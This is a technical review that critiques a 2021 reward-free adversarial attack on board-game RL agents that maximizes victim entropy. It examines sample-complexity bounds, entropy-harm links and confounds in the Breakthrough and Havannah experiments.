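The number of episodes this method needs grows as S²AL⁵/δ², plus a term that matters less as δ gets smaller. Jin and colleagues also prove that every method needs at least on the order of S²AL²/δ² episodes, whereas SAL²/δ² are enough for one reward function that the agent knows from the start. Preparing for every possible reward thus takes S times as much data, because the agent has to learn how likely each of the S possible next states is for each state and action. With a known reward, it needs to learn only one number for each state and action, which is how good the next state will be on average.

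Later work has reduced the dependence on L but not the extra factor of S. In 2021, Ménard and colleagues reduced the number of episodes to S²AL³/δ². Ridel and Cohen (2026) proved in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors if the transition probabilities can change from step to step.

The factor disappears if the agent must prepare for only a limited number of fixed reward functions. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) obtained SAL³/δ² for that case, but only for very small δ. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) removed the restriction on δ for an agent that knows the reward functions before exploring.

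The result that Fujimoto and colleagues quote as their Theorem 3 comes from Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework*. Instead of pursuing a separate goal for each state, the agent in this method maximizes the Rényi entropy of its visits to combinations of state and action, which makes it visit them as evenly as it can. They prefer Rényi to Shannon entropy because it falls steeply when the agent almost never visits some combination. The agent needs one such policy for each of the L steps. It can then find a policy within 3δ of the best for any reward function, with probability at least 1 − p, if the number of recorded episodes M satisfies

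M ≥ c × (L²SA/δ)^(2(β + 1)) × (L/A) × ln(SAL/(pδ)), where β = α/(2(1 − α))

Here α is the order of the Rényi entropy and c is an unspecified constant. The required number of episodes grows to infinity as α approaches 1, where Rényi entropy becomes Shannon entropy. Fujimoto and colleagues used α = 0.5, which makes β 0.5 and the exponent 3.

For a game with a million states, 20 actions, 20 steps and δ = 0.1, L²SA/δ is 8 × 10¹⁰ and L/A is 1. The theorem therefore requires about (8 × 10¹⁰)³, or 5 × 10³², episodes, ignoring the constant and the logarithm. The 100,000 transitions in the 2021 experiments would equal only 5,000 episodes of 20 steps. Even a toy game with 100 states, 2 actions and 5 steps would need 2.5 × 10¹² episodes for δ = 0.5.

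The next table applies several bounds to the game with a million states. It omits constants and logarithms but includes the terms that matter less when δ is small, because some of them are by far the largest at δ = 0.1.

| Bound | Reward functions covered | Episodes | For the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | any | S²AL⁵/δ² + S⁴AL⁷/δ | 3 × 10³⁵ |
| Zhang and colleagues, order 0.5 | any | (L²SA/δ)³ × L/A | 5 × 10³² |
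| Ménard and colleagues | any | S²AL³/δ² | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Li, Yan and colleagues | a limited number, fixed | SAL³/δ² + S⁴A⁴L⁶/δ | 1 × 10³⁸ |
| Ridel and Cohen | a limited number, fixed | SAL³/δ² + S²AL⁴/δ | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Chen and Zhang | a limited number, known in advance | SAL³/δ² | 2 × 10¹³ |

No attacker could collect even the smallest of these amounts by playing games one at a time. The attack may still succeed with less data, because the bounds are set high enough to suffice in every environment of a given size, including the hardest, and they treat every state as unrelated to the others. A neural network can apply what it learns from one position to similar ones.

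*Uncertainty-Aware Reward-Free Exploration with General Function Approximation* (2024) reviews theoretical work in which the amount of data needed depends on the number of features that describe the environment, not the number of states. But that work mostly assumes that the environment depends linearly on the features, and nobody has shown that this holds for Breakthrough or Havannah.

Experiments also needed far less data than the bounds require. Zhang and colleagues tested their method in a set of connected rooms that an agent sees only from its own viewpoint. With 8,000 recorded steps, the method planned policies that earned more than 80% of the best possible return, averaged over different goals. Three earlier exploration methods needed 16,000 steps. Planning with data from random play did not succeed.

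### Does the theory cover the 2021 attacker?

The 2021 attacker differs from the one in the theorem in how it explores, as well as in the amount of data. Zhang and colleagues maximize the entropy of visits to states and actions, whereas Fujimoto and colleagues maximize the entropy of the attacker's choices within each state it reaches. An agent can choose evenly among its actions in every state it reaches and still miss most of the environment.

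Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chain of five states, where one action takes the agent to the next state and the other sends it back to the start. A policy that maximizes the Rényi entropy of visits tries all ten combinations of state and action within 44 steps on average. The 2021 exploration reward, by contrast, would be highest for an agent that chooses its action by a fair coin toss at every step. In a chain this short, that agent reaches the last state after about 30 steps, but if the end were 20 forward moves away, it would need about two million.

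The theorem also requires rewards between 0 and 1, but those in the 2021 algorithm range from −1 to ln 20 (about 3.00) for a victim with 20 moves. They can be shifted and scaled down by a factor of about four to fit, but δ must then shrink by the same factor to keep the same accuracy. With an exponent of 3, this multiplies the required number of episodes by about 64.

The theorem also covers every possible reward function, which is more than the attacker needs, since it uses only one. The bounds for a limited number of rewards need less data and seem to fit better, but Li, Yan and colleagues assume that the reward functions are independent of the recorded data. Empirical victim entropy breaks that assumption because it is calculated from the same data. An attacker could avoid this by counting the victim's moves in one set of games and storing transitions from another.

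### What the corollary guarantees

Corollary 1 of the 2021 paper replaces the arbitrary reward function in Theorem 3 with empirical victim entropy. If the theorem's conditions hold, the attacker can compute a policy that, with probability at least 1 − p, comes within 3δ of the maximum empirical victim entropy any policy could achieve. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that designers who want to train reward-free attackers now have "some guarantees".

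The guarantee applies to the estimated entropy, which can be wrong. If the estimate is off by at most η in every state, the attacker may fall short of the highest possible true victim entropy by as much as 3δ + 2Lη. Over L = 20 steps, an error of half a nat per state adds 20 nats to this possible shortfall, a third of the most entropy that a victim with 20 moves available at each step can produce. In a state that the attacker has seen only once, the error can reach 3 nats.

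An attacker can satisfy the corollary without harming the victim. Suppose it can steer the game into one of two positions. In the first, the victim has four moves that all win, and it chooses among them with equal probability. In the second, the victim has only one legal move, which loses. The victim's entropy is 1.39 nats in the first position and zero in the second, so an attacker that followed the corollary perfectly would choose the first and lose every game. To link high entropy to harm, Fujimoto and colleagues assume that the game leaves a victim close to winning with only a few good moves.

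## When does making the victim less certain hurt it?

Since an attacker can maximize victim entropy and still lose, the attack needs a link between entropy and harm. Fujimoto and colleagues argue for one mostly from intuition. If people surround an autonomous car, nobody wants it to choose "stop" and "go" with equal probability, and in most tasks a policy that chose uniformly in every state would be useless. For board games, the argument runs roughly as follows:

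1. In certain states, especially close to a win, only a few moves are good, so a skilled player has low entropy there.
2. High entropy therefore means that the victim has no clear choice.
3. An attacker that steers towards high entropy keeps the victim away from states where it is sure to win, which lowers its return.

Fujimoto and colleagues claim only that victim entropy and victim value are inversely correlated in some environments. They later suggest this correlation as a possible reason for their success at Breakthrough. They had the victim's action values but did not measure the correlation.

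A frozen victim's action probabilities in each state never change, so it is also slightly misleading to say that an attacker makes it less certain. The attacker can only influence which states come up, so the question is whether the victim does badly in the states where its choices are already spread out.

### How often do only a few moves work?

Computers have solved every chess position with up to six pieces, so researchers can tell which moves in such a position are mistakes. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used these solutions to study about 25 million positions from online and tournament games. They called a move a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They left out positions where the player was already lost or could not blunder. Positions with only one correct move and positions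 with only one blunder were both common. So even near the end of a game, the number of good moves for a winning player can range from one to nearly all of them.

People also blundered more often when they had more bad moves to choose from. An attacker facing a fallible victim should therefore seek positions with few good moves, although the entropy argument implies that it should avoid them.

Outside board games, the choice of action often matters little. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) give the example of a car on an empty highway, which can speed up or slow down slightly without consequence. But when another car brakes hard in front of it, it must slow down at once. They call this second kind of state critical. They trained their agents with a bonus for acting randomly, to make them act randomly where the choice hardly mattered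 and purposefully where it did. A victim trained this way has its highest entropy where a bad choice harms it least.

### What the entropy of a softmax captures

In the first board-game experiments, the attacker's reward was the Rényi entropy of a softmax over the victim's action values. The calculations that follow are an analysis of the paper's definitions, not findings of the paper.

Suppose the victim has 20 legal moves, one that wins at once and is worth +1, and 19 that lose and are worth −1. At a temperature of 1, the softmax gives the winning move a probability of

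e¹/(e¹ + 19e⁻¹) = 0.28

A greedy victim with the same action values always plays the winning move. The softmax spreads its probability widely because a gap of 2 between action values is small at this temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the winning move would get nearly all the probability. The entropy therefore measures how flat the action values are relative to an arbitrary temperature, and a victim that always plays the winning move can still have high entropy.

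The table varies the number of winning moves.

| Winning moves out of 20 | Softmax player picks a winning move | Greedy player picks a winning move | Rényi entropy of order 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | always | 3.00 |
| 19 | 99% | always | 2.98 |
| 5 | 71% | always | 2.76 |
| 1 | 28% | always | 2.88 |
| 0 | 0% | never | 3.00 |

Under any softmax, the victim's entropy is the same when every move wins as when every move loses, because adding the same number to all the action values leaves the probabilities unchanged. Entropy depends on the differences between the action values, not on whether the victim is winning. An attacker that maximizes entropy would also choose a position with 20 winning moves over one with a single winning move, even if the victim did choose its moves by softmax and would miss the single winning move 72% of the time.

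The scores in the table are also close together. If action values stay between −1 and +1, a position with 20 legal moves scores between about 2.76 and 3.00, and a position with 26 scores at least 3.02. So if the softmax covers only legal moves, which the pseudocode does not specify, this attacker too is largely rewarded for giving the victim more moves. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026), in which a learning agent asks a larger model for help when its own entropy is high, avoids this problem by dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the number of actions, a step the 2021 attacker omits.

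Discounting flattens the action values further. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if an optimal, greedy victim is n moves from winning a game with no intermediate rewards, the value of its position is γⁿ. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the victim has 20 moves available, one leading to a win 20 steps later and the other 19 to a loss 20 steps later. The values are then about +0.12 and −0.12, and the softmax gives the winning move a probability of only 6%, compared with 5% under a uniform choice. The entropy is within 0.001 nats of its maximum. Far from the end of a game, a victim with accurate action values therefore has close to maximum entropy whether it is winning or losing.

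Near the end of a game, the victim's entropy can fall for two reasons. The victim may have a winning move, which is the case Fujimoto and colleagues have in mind. Or the attacker may be about to win, and the victim may have only one move that stops it. Avoiding low entropy keeps the attacker out of the first situation, but it also discourages the attacker from making threats the victim must answer.

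### Is a spread-out policy a sign of doubt?

Policies learned by other methods have action probabilities of their own, and researchers use the entropy of these probabilities as a sign of uncertainty. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) tested whether this entropy is higher in unfamiliar situations. They trained agents on four levels of CoinRun, a platform game, and kept the eight agents that reached the maximum score. Entropy fell during training, as expected, but the finished agents' entropy only weakly separated states in new levels from states in the training levels. When one state of each kind was picked at random, the median agent had higher entropy in the new-level state 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure ranged from 52% to 76% across agents. The signal weakened as the agents improved, since the median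 had been 74% after a single training update.

An agent may play well on a new level, so unfamiliarity is an imperfect measure of difficulty. A more direct problem is that several actions can be equally good. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) notes that robots trained on demonstrations often learn several valid ways to continue, so the variance of their actions reveals little about uncertainty. Huang and colleagues found that action values identified critical states more reliably than policy entropy did, because an agent rewarded for randomness may raise its entropy in ways that don't affect what it does.

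### When uncertainty is harmless or useful

In rock-paper-scissors, choosing evenly among the three moves is optimal, as Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, measured how much difference this makes. They matched players against 43 programs, mostly from old competitions, in games of 1,000 rounds. A player that always chose rock lost all 1,000 rounds to its worst opponent. A uniform player lost by about 9 points to its worst opponent, and even that was an artifact of picking the largest of many noisy results. Among agents that learned by playing against copies of themselves and chose by softmax, those with higher temperatures were harder to exploit:

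| Temperature | Average loss to the worst opponent, in points |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 516 |
| 0.5 | 164 |
| 1 | 52 |
| 2 | 11 |

An entropy-maximizing attacker can miss an easy win in this game. If a victim always plays rock after its opponent plays rock, and otherwise picks each move with equal probability, the attacker maximizes the victim's entropy by never playing rock. It then breaks even on average. An attacker that alternated between rock and paper would win every second round and break even on average in the others, gaining about 500 points over 1,000 rounds.

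Some defenders deliberately raise their own entropy. *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization* (Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues, 2006) describes drones that patrol a region while an adversary watches for patterns. Its methods make the drones' routes as random as possible while keeping the expected reward above a chosen minimum. With one method, the expected reward fell from 29.1 to 20.3 as a measure of total entropy rose from 3.1 to 9.9. This supports the intuition that randomness lowers an agent's reward, but the designers changed the policy itself, which an attacker facing a frozen victim cannot do. They accepted the loss because a predictable drone is easier to attack, but where there is a single best move, randomizing can only hurt the player.

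A victim can also be confident and wrong, as even very strong Go programs sometimes are. An attacker that seeks high entropy would steer the game away from such blunders. The best measurements of how often models are confidently wrong come from language models solving reasoning problems with no attacker. According to *EDGE-GRPO* (2025), most of the trained models it examined had lower entropy on average when they were right. But for many models, about half of the wrong answers had below-average entropy, and nearly a third of the right answers had above-average entropy. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) tracked a model's entropy during training at the most important points in its answers. By the end, the model was more confident at these points in wrong answers than in right ones.

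*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) had models redo parts of their answers. If the original answer was right, restarting from a high-entropy stretch, where the model was less certain, made another right answer much less likely than restarting from a low-entropy one. If the original answer was wrong, the model usually failed again from a low-entropy stretch and did better from a high-entropy one. If game-playing agents behave similarly, steering a victim towards high entropy would hurt it when it is playing well but might help it when it is about to blunder.

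### A reward for long games

Maximizing victim entropy could also encourage the attacker to prolong the game, whether or not the victim becomes uncertain in any useful sense. The entropy of a choice among a fixed list of moves is never negative, so an attacker that adds it up over a game can only gain from further turns, just as it would from a constant bonus for each one. The same is true of the exploration reward. This point too is analysis, not a finding of the 2021 paper.

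If a victim has 20 legal moves on every turn and its uncertainty is scored by the softmax entropy, each turn gives the attacker between 2.76 and 3.00 nats, which is nearly a constant bonus. With the offline attacker's discount factor of 0.5, always reaching positions where the victim is most uncertain, rather than least uncertain, is worth at most 0.48 nats in total. Postponing the end of the game by one turn is worth at least 2.76 nats. The attacker would even avoid winning, because a win ends the game and gives no reward.

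The low discount factor limits how far ahead this incentive reaches. If every turn gives the same reward h, the discounted total is h for one more turn, 1.94h for five and 1.998h for ten. The attacker therefore gains a lot by avoiding an immediate end but very little by making the game last ten more turns instead of five. When the attacker estimates entropy from counts, the estimate is zero for many positions, which weakens the incentive further.

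Agents that receive a bonus for their own entropy have shown the same behavior. In *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) put an agent on a chain of five positions, where each step gave a reward of −0.05 until it reached the end. The entropy bonus was initially about 0.14 per step, so the agent gained roughly 0.09 per step by wandering and nothing by finishing. With a fixed weight on the bonus, it hardly ever finished. In a walking task, a simulated robot did the splits and stayed in place, which made its episodes longer. Subtracting the average bonus, so that a typical step added no bonus, solved the problem on the chain and reduced it in the walking task.

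Work on imitation learning had found the same effect with rewards unrelated to entropy. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that a reward that is always positive acts as a survival bonus, whatever it was meant to measure, and that this bonus alone is often enough for an agent to solve a task. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) warns that an agent may repeat the same loop to collect such rewards and never complete its task.

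Whether prolonging a game counts as harm depends on the definition. Fujimoto and colleagues treat extra moves as a negative side effect. A victim n moves from winning has a value of γⁿ, so a slower win is worth less to it, although it still wins. They saw longer games in Breakthrough but not in Havannah. Training an attacker with a constant reward per turn would be the natural way to test how much of this came from the victim's uncertainty. Their offline comparison attacker with random rewards can't test this, because its rewards average zero and so give it little reason to prolong a game.

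### Surprising an opponent that can learn

Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, also set one policy to maximize another's uncertainty, but they did it to train an agent. Two policies, Explore and Control, take turns steering the same body. Explore tries to leave the agent in situations that will surprise Control, and Control tries to get back to familiar ones. They compete over

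max over Explore, min over Control: −E[Σ log p(oₜ)]

where the sum runs over Control's turn and p(oₜ) is the probability that a model, fitted to what the agent has seen in the current episode, assigns to the observation oₜ. An unlikely observation has a small p and contributes a large surprise. Victim entropy, by contrast, measures how varied the victim's actions are, and a victim can act very predictably in a situation it finds surprising.

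In a set of rooms, some with flashing lights, Control first learned to retreat to a dark room. Explore then learned to go back to the lights, and Control eventually learned to lock a door to keep Explore away from them. The combined agent, trained without any game reward, scored higher than four other methods in three of four Atari games. Pressure towards uncertainty made this agent more capable because Control could learn from it, which a frozen victim cannot do.

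The experiment also illustrates a weakness of using uncertainty as a reward. Agents that seek surprise tend to get stuck in front of anything random, which researchers call the noisy TV problem. An entropy-maximizing attacker could get stuck in the same way in positions where the victim acts at random but its choice makes no difference. In Adversarial Surprise, Control counters this by leaving noisy places, and the proof that the method explores well assumes that Control can always reach a quiet place during its turn. A frozen victim has no reason to avoid noisy positions, so an attacker could keep collecting entropy there without ever hurting it.

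## What happened when the attack was tried on board games?

Fujimoto and colleagues tested their attack on two board games, Breakthrough and Havannah. In the first experiment the attacker could read the victim's policy, and in the second it saw only the victim's moves. In the second experiment, attackers trained on empirical victim entropy won nearly every game of Breakthrough, but in Havannah they did no better than attackers trained on random numbers. It is far from clear that entropy explains the success in Breakthrough, because the attackers being compared also differed in other ways.

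### The games, the victims and the attackers

In Breakthrough, each player starts with two full rows of pieces at opposite ends of a board, usually 8 by 8. A piece moves one square forward, straight or diagonally, and captures only diagonally. A player wins by getting a piece to the far row or by capturing all the opponent's pieces. Pieces never move backwards, so every game ends, and draws are impossible. On an 8-by-8 board, a player's 16 pieces can make at most 88 moves in total without reaching the last row, so a game lasts at most 177 moves.

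In Havannah, players take turns placing stones on a hexagonal board, usually with 8 or 10 cells along each side. Stones never move. A player wins by completing a ring around at least one cell, a bridge between two corners, or a fork that connects three edges. Draws are extremely rare.

The victims were deep Q-networks that had trained for 500,000 games against an opponent that moved at random, and they beat that opponent in 95% to 99% of games. Fujimoto and colleagues also tried self-play, but none of the resulting agents could win consistently. So neither victim had trained against an opponent that was trying to win, unlike the simulated robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked.

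Four types of attacker took part in the first experiment:

- The normal attacker learned from wins and losses.
- The antagonistic value agent received −V(s′) after each move, where V(s′) is the victim's value for the new state.
- The move maximizer received, on each turn, a reward equal to the number of moves it had made so far.
- The entropy attacker received the Rényi entropy of a softmax over the victim's action values.

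The paper describes the move maximizer as relying on knowledge of the environment, since its designer has to know that a greedy player takes the shortest route to a win. But it needs no information about its victim. It only has to count turns, which makes it more thoroughly reward-free than the entropy attacker.

Ten attackers of each type, with different random seeds, trained against the same victim. The spread among the ten reflects luck in the attackers' training. It doesn't show how the attack would do against a second victim, even one trained in exactly the same way.

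### Why the test games began at random

The victim and attacker both played greedily in the test games, so they would have played the same game every time if they had started from the same position. To vary the games, Fujimoto and colleagues had the victim start each one against a random player. After a fixed number of moves, typically 5 to 10 per side depending on the board game, the attacker took over from the random player and finished the game. They ran this test every 500 games during the attacker's training, typically with 100 test games each time, and recorded the winner and number of moves.

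This is a sensible way to get varied games without adding random mistakes later, but it puts the attacker at a disadvantage. A piece in the front row of a standard Breakthrough board can reach the far side in six moves, so a victim that rushed forward could be one move from winning after a five-move opening.

The victims in these tests played greedily, so each had one fixed move in every position and its policy had zero entropy. An attacker therefore couldn't have won by making the victim's choice of move more random. It must have won by reaching positions where the victim's fixed move was bad.

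### Is a longer game worse for the victim?

Fujimoto and colleagues measured harm by the length of games as well as by win rates. They argue that an expert player wants to win as quickly as possible, so an attacker that causes delay does damage even if it never wins. They had already claimed in their earlier workshop paper that antagonistic behavior can be measured independently of wins and losses.

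Their Theorem 1 connects length to value. A victim n moves from winning has a position worth γⁿ, so if the position has value V, the number of moves left is

n = log V / log γ

which is the logarithm of V to base γ. With γ = 0.9, a victim 21 moves from winning has a value of 0.11, and a victim 90 moves from winning has a value of 0.00008.

The theorem holds for a finite, deterministic, zero-sum game with alternating turns and no intermediate rewards. The victim must also play greedily according to an optimal value function and go on to win. These last two conditions cause problems in the experiments.

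The victims' value functions came from games against random opponents, so they were hardly optimal. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2023) argue in *Minimax Exploiter* that a fixed player's value function will almost never be accurate for the opponent it currently faces. If a victim's values were optimal, an attacker could not disprove them by delaying its loss. From a position worth 0.11, an optimal victim wins within 21 moves however well the attacker resists. If one attacker holds out for 90 moves where another lasted 21, either the victim is far from optimal or the attacker that lasted 21 moves resisted badly, and the theorem can't be used to determine which.

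It also doesn't cover games the victim loses. A victim that is n moves from losing has a value of −γⁿ, so delay helps it: with γ = 0.9, its value rises from −0.11 at 21 moves to almost zero at 90. When an attacker wins some games and loses others, the average length mixes delays that hurt the victim with delays that help it.

Fujimoto and colleagues write that their experiments verify the theorem for some games. But they report only game lengths, and checking the theorem would also require the victim's values. They acknowledge that the measure may fail in Go, where a program may keep playing until it has no moves left.

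### When the attacker could read the policy

The table gives the results after 100,000 training games. The paper does not define the ranges marked ±.

| Attacker | Breakthrough wins | Breakthrough moves | Havannah wins | Havannah moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | about 0% | about 21 | about 40% | about 70 |
| Antagonistic value | 40 ± 15% | 90 ± 5 | about 40% | about 70 |
| Move maximizer | slightly below 20 ± 10% | slightly above 90 | about 40% | about 70 |
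| Victim entropy | about 0% | well above 21 | 50 ± 10% | 64 ± 2 |

In Breakthrough, the entropy attackers almost never won, but all ten learned to make games longer. The paper interprets this as the closest thing to purely antagonistic behavior, since the attackers caused side effects without learning to win. But the move maximizers also prolonged their games, without using the victim's policy, and won nearly a fifth of them. Because of this, and because the entropy attackers' reward favors long games anyway, longer games are poor evidence that these attackers learned anything about their victims.

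The normal attackers seem to have failed to learn. The average of 90 moves must count both players' moves, at least on the standard board, where one player can make at most 89. The average of 21 therefore means ten or eleven moves per player. If the count includes the opening, the normal attackers chose at most five or six moves before losing. They had almost never won in training, so they had little to learn from.

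Fujimoto and colleagues nevertheless take this failure as a sign that the Breakthrough victim was strong, and rank it above the Havannah victim, which won only about 60% of games against normal attackers. But the antagonistic value agents won 40% of games against the Breakthrough victim, so it had weaknesses that deep Q-learning from wins and losses didn't find.

The antagonistic value agent's games may have been so long because its reward can favor prolonging a winning game over finishing it. Suppose its discount factor is 0.9. If the victim's value stays at −0.5, the attacker earns 0.5 per turn, for a discounted total of up to 5, while finishing the game earns it about 1. The reward can also favor giving up when the attacker is behind. If the victim's value stays at +0.5, the attacker loses 0.5 per turn, for a discounted total of 4.4 over twenty turns, while losing the game immediately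 takes away about 1. Bairamian and colleagues, who also reward an attacker for lowering its opponent's value, shift that part of the reward so that it is never positive, which stops the attacker from going round in circles to collect it.

In Havannah, by contrast, the entropy attackers won about 50% of games, compared with about 40% for the others, and their games were shorter. All ten showed the decline in length. By the paper's harm measure, the attackers that won most often did the least damage. This is a good reason to distrust the measure, since losing is clearly worse for a victim than winning slowly.

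Whether the difference in win rates is real depends on what ±10 means. If it is the standard deviation among the ten attackers, the standard error is about 3 points and the difference is probably not due to chance. If it is a standard error, chance could easily explain the difference. The paper's text describes the entropy attackers' win rate as "similar" to the normal attackers'.

The Havannah result still deserves some weight, because the game removes one of the flaws in victim entropy. The number of legal moves equals the number of empty cells, which depends only on how many stones the players have placed, so the attacker can't raise the victim's entropy on a given turn by giving it more moves. It has to look for positions where the victim's action values are close together. If the ten-point advantage is real, it is the best evidence in the paper that such positions are bad for a victim.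 The shorter games are harder to explain, since an entropy attacker gains by prolonging the game.

### When the attacker saw only moves

In the second experiment, the attackers learned offline from recorded games. Fujimoto and colleagues trained one type of attacker on empirical victim entropy, one on game results, and one on rewards drawn at random from −1, 0 and 1. The three types did not train under the same conditions.

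| Reward | Discount factor | Penalty for unrecorded states | Breakthrough wins | Havannah wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical victim entropy | 0.5 | −1 | close to 100% | about the same for all three |
| Game results | 0.9 | none reported | 40 ± 20% | about the same for all three |
| Random | 0.9 | none reported | about 10% | about the same for all three |

The success in Breakthrough surprised Fujimoto and colleagues, who write that they have no clear, intuitive explanation for it. It is even more surprising given the first experiment, where the entropy attackers had better information about the victim's entropy but did much worse. They won almost no games when they had the victim's action values, but nearly all their games when they had only rough counts of its moves.

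The other two attackers also improved. Attackers that learned from game results went from about 0% in the first experiment to 40% in the second, with the same kind of reward. Even those that learned from random rewards won more often than the normal attackers had. The second experiment made the victim easier to beat regardless of what the attacker learned from. The more varied games from the exploration phase may explain this, but the paper does not test it.

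The entropy attackers also learned quickly, reaching near-optimal play "immediately", according to the paper. The first test came after 500 updates of 256 transitions each, or 128,000 samples from a set of 100,000, so the network had gone through its data little more than once. Deep Q-learning estimates the value of later moves using a copy of the network, which these attackers refreshed every 100 updates, or about five times by the first test. That left little opportunity to learn the consequences of moves far in advance. If the attackers were already winning by then, they needed very little planning to beat this victim.

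### Too few wins to learn from

Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that entropy provided a useful signal where wins and losses did not. If there were about 5,000 recorded games, the exploring attacker won fewer than 50 of them, since its win rate was under 1%. An attacker learning from results would have had very few wins to learn from, while every recorded position had an entropy score.

The shortage of winning games plausibly explains why the attackers that learned from results did worse. It does not explain how the entropy attackers learned to win, since they had just as few winning games and weren't told which ones they were. The attackers that learned from results could also learn from losses, and each had thousands of them.

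A direct test would be to add more wins to the data. These could come from the antagonistic value agent, which won about 40% of its games against this victim. If attackers trained on results then caught up with those trained on entropy, the shortage of wins would be the likely cause of the gap. If they stayed far behind, entropy would look more useful.

### The lower discount factor

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that the choice of discount factor can matter a great deal when an agent learns from a fixed set of data. They derive an upper limit on how far a cautious offline learner falls short of the best policy. One part of the limit comes from having too little data and grows as

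1/(1 − γ)²

This is 100 for γ = 0.9 and 4 for γ = 0.5, so the lower discount factor makes errors from limited data about 25 times less important. The other part of the limit is the loss from being short-sighted. If 0.9 is the discount factor that matters, training with 0.5 adds at most 8 times the largest possible reward. Which effect is larger depends on the data.

Hu and colleagues also prove that a lower discount factor acts as a form of pessimism. Training with a discount factor of 0.5 leads to the same policy as training with 0.9 while assuming a 44% chance, at every step, of being sent to the worst possible state. An attacker that assumes this will concentrate on its next few moves.

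It is uncertain how much of this applies to the 2021 attackers. Hu and colleagues found that a lower discount factor helped in two situations. In the first, the data was small or unrepresentative and the learner already had some other form of caution. In the second, the data was large and representative and the learner had no other form of caution. The 2021 attackers fit neither situation well, because they used ordinary deep Q-learning, with little other caution, on data that contained hardly any winning play.

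To find out, one would train entropy attackers with a discount factor of 0.9 and the other two kinds with 0.5. The result would need some care to interpret for attackers that learn from wins and losses, because a low discount factor gives distant outcomes little weight. A win ten of the attacker's own moves away counts for 0.35 at 0.9 but 0.001 at 0.5.

### The penalty for unrecorded states

Only the entropy attackers received −1 for states without a recorded victim move. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that such a difference could matter. They trained offline learners on dozens of standard datasets after replacing the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. Many of the policies still performed well, and some beat policies trained on the true rewards.

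Their explanation is that offline learners avoid situations missing from their data, and that in many datasets this alone leads to good behavior. In one small example, an agent has to reach a key without touching lava. Recordings stop as soon as the agent touches the lava, so the longest recordings are the successful ones. A learner that tries to stay within the recorded data for as long as possible heads for the key, even if its reward has nothing to do with the key.

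Breakthrough recordings have a similar bias, because games that the attacker loses quickly produce short recordings. An attacker that tried to stay within the data would learn to survive. Breakthrough must end and can't be a draw, so an attacker that survives long enough wins.

Two things count against this explanation. The learners that Li and colleagues studied have caution built into their algorithms, while the 2021 attackers had only the penalty. The penalty also probably applied to few stored transitions, except perhaps those that ended a game.

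The paper does not make clear whether the final positions of games received −1 or 0. The attacker lost more than 99% of the recorded games, so nearly every final position in its data was a defeat. If these positions received −1, a penalty meant for unexplored states would have worked as a penalty for losing, and the attacker would have learned from game results after all. The few wins would also have received −1, but they were too rare to affect its learning much.

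If the victim played greedily while the attacker was counting, all the other rewards would be zero, so the same penalty would be decisive. The attackers' near-perfect win rate would then have nothing to do with uncertainty.

Li and colleagues recommend testing offline learners with wrong rewards as well as the true one, to distinguish what an agent learns from its reward and what it learns by staying within the data. The random-reward attackers were not a proper test of this because they lacked the penalty. A proper test would run all three types of attacker with the penalty and then without it. A further run should set the reward for final positions to zero.

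### Counting the victim's options

If the victim made occasional random moves while the attacker was counting, its true entropy depended only on how many legal moves it had. This could explain why the attack worked in one game and not the other. In Havannah, the victim has the same number of legal moves in every position on a given turn, so its true entropy would be the same wherever the attacker placed its stone. In Breakthrough, the number starts at 22 on the standard board and then depends on which pieces have advanced, blocked each other or been captured.

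The explanation doesn't make clear why giving an opponent more moves should help to beat it. One guess is that the attacker gives its opponent more moves by leaving the opponent's pieces alone and running for the far row. Someone could replace the entropy of each recorded position with the logarithm of the number of legal moves and train the attacker again. If it still won nearly every game, that would show that watching the victim had contributed nothing.

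### Weak victims

The Breakthrough victim had trained only against random opponents, which seldom carry out a threat, so it had little reason to learn defense. It could win almost every training game by advancing and ignoring its opponent. Any attacker that consistently pushed a piece forward might then beat it. Attackers trained on random rewards won 10% of their games against the victim, compared with 1% to 5% for players that moved at random, which is consistent with this explanation.

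The Havannah victim looks weaker still. Attackers trained on random rewards did about as well against it as those trained on game results. It loses so many games to the random-reward attackers that a better attacker could not win many more, which makes it a poor test of any attack.

Fujimoto and colleagues use the weakness of the Havannah victim to explain opposite results in two experiments. They suggest that the entropy attacker did well in the first because a weaker victim is easier to subvert, and failed in the second because a weaker victim is mostly guessing, so its moves reveal less. Both explanations could be true, since the attacker had more information in the first experiment. But an explanation that fits either outcome would need a separate test, such as attacking several victims of different strengths in the same game.

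Much stronger opponents exist for both games. LAMSADE, a research laboratory at Université Paris-Dauphine, reports that one program by two of its researchers won gold medals at the same Computer Olympiad in Breakthrough and on two sizes of Havannah board. A few fixed strategies, such as always moving the most advanced piece, would be worth trying against the 2021 victims before turning to a program that strong. If one of these strategies won nearly every Breakthrough game, the attackers' success would reveal very little about learning from a victim's behavior.

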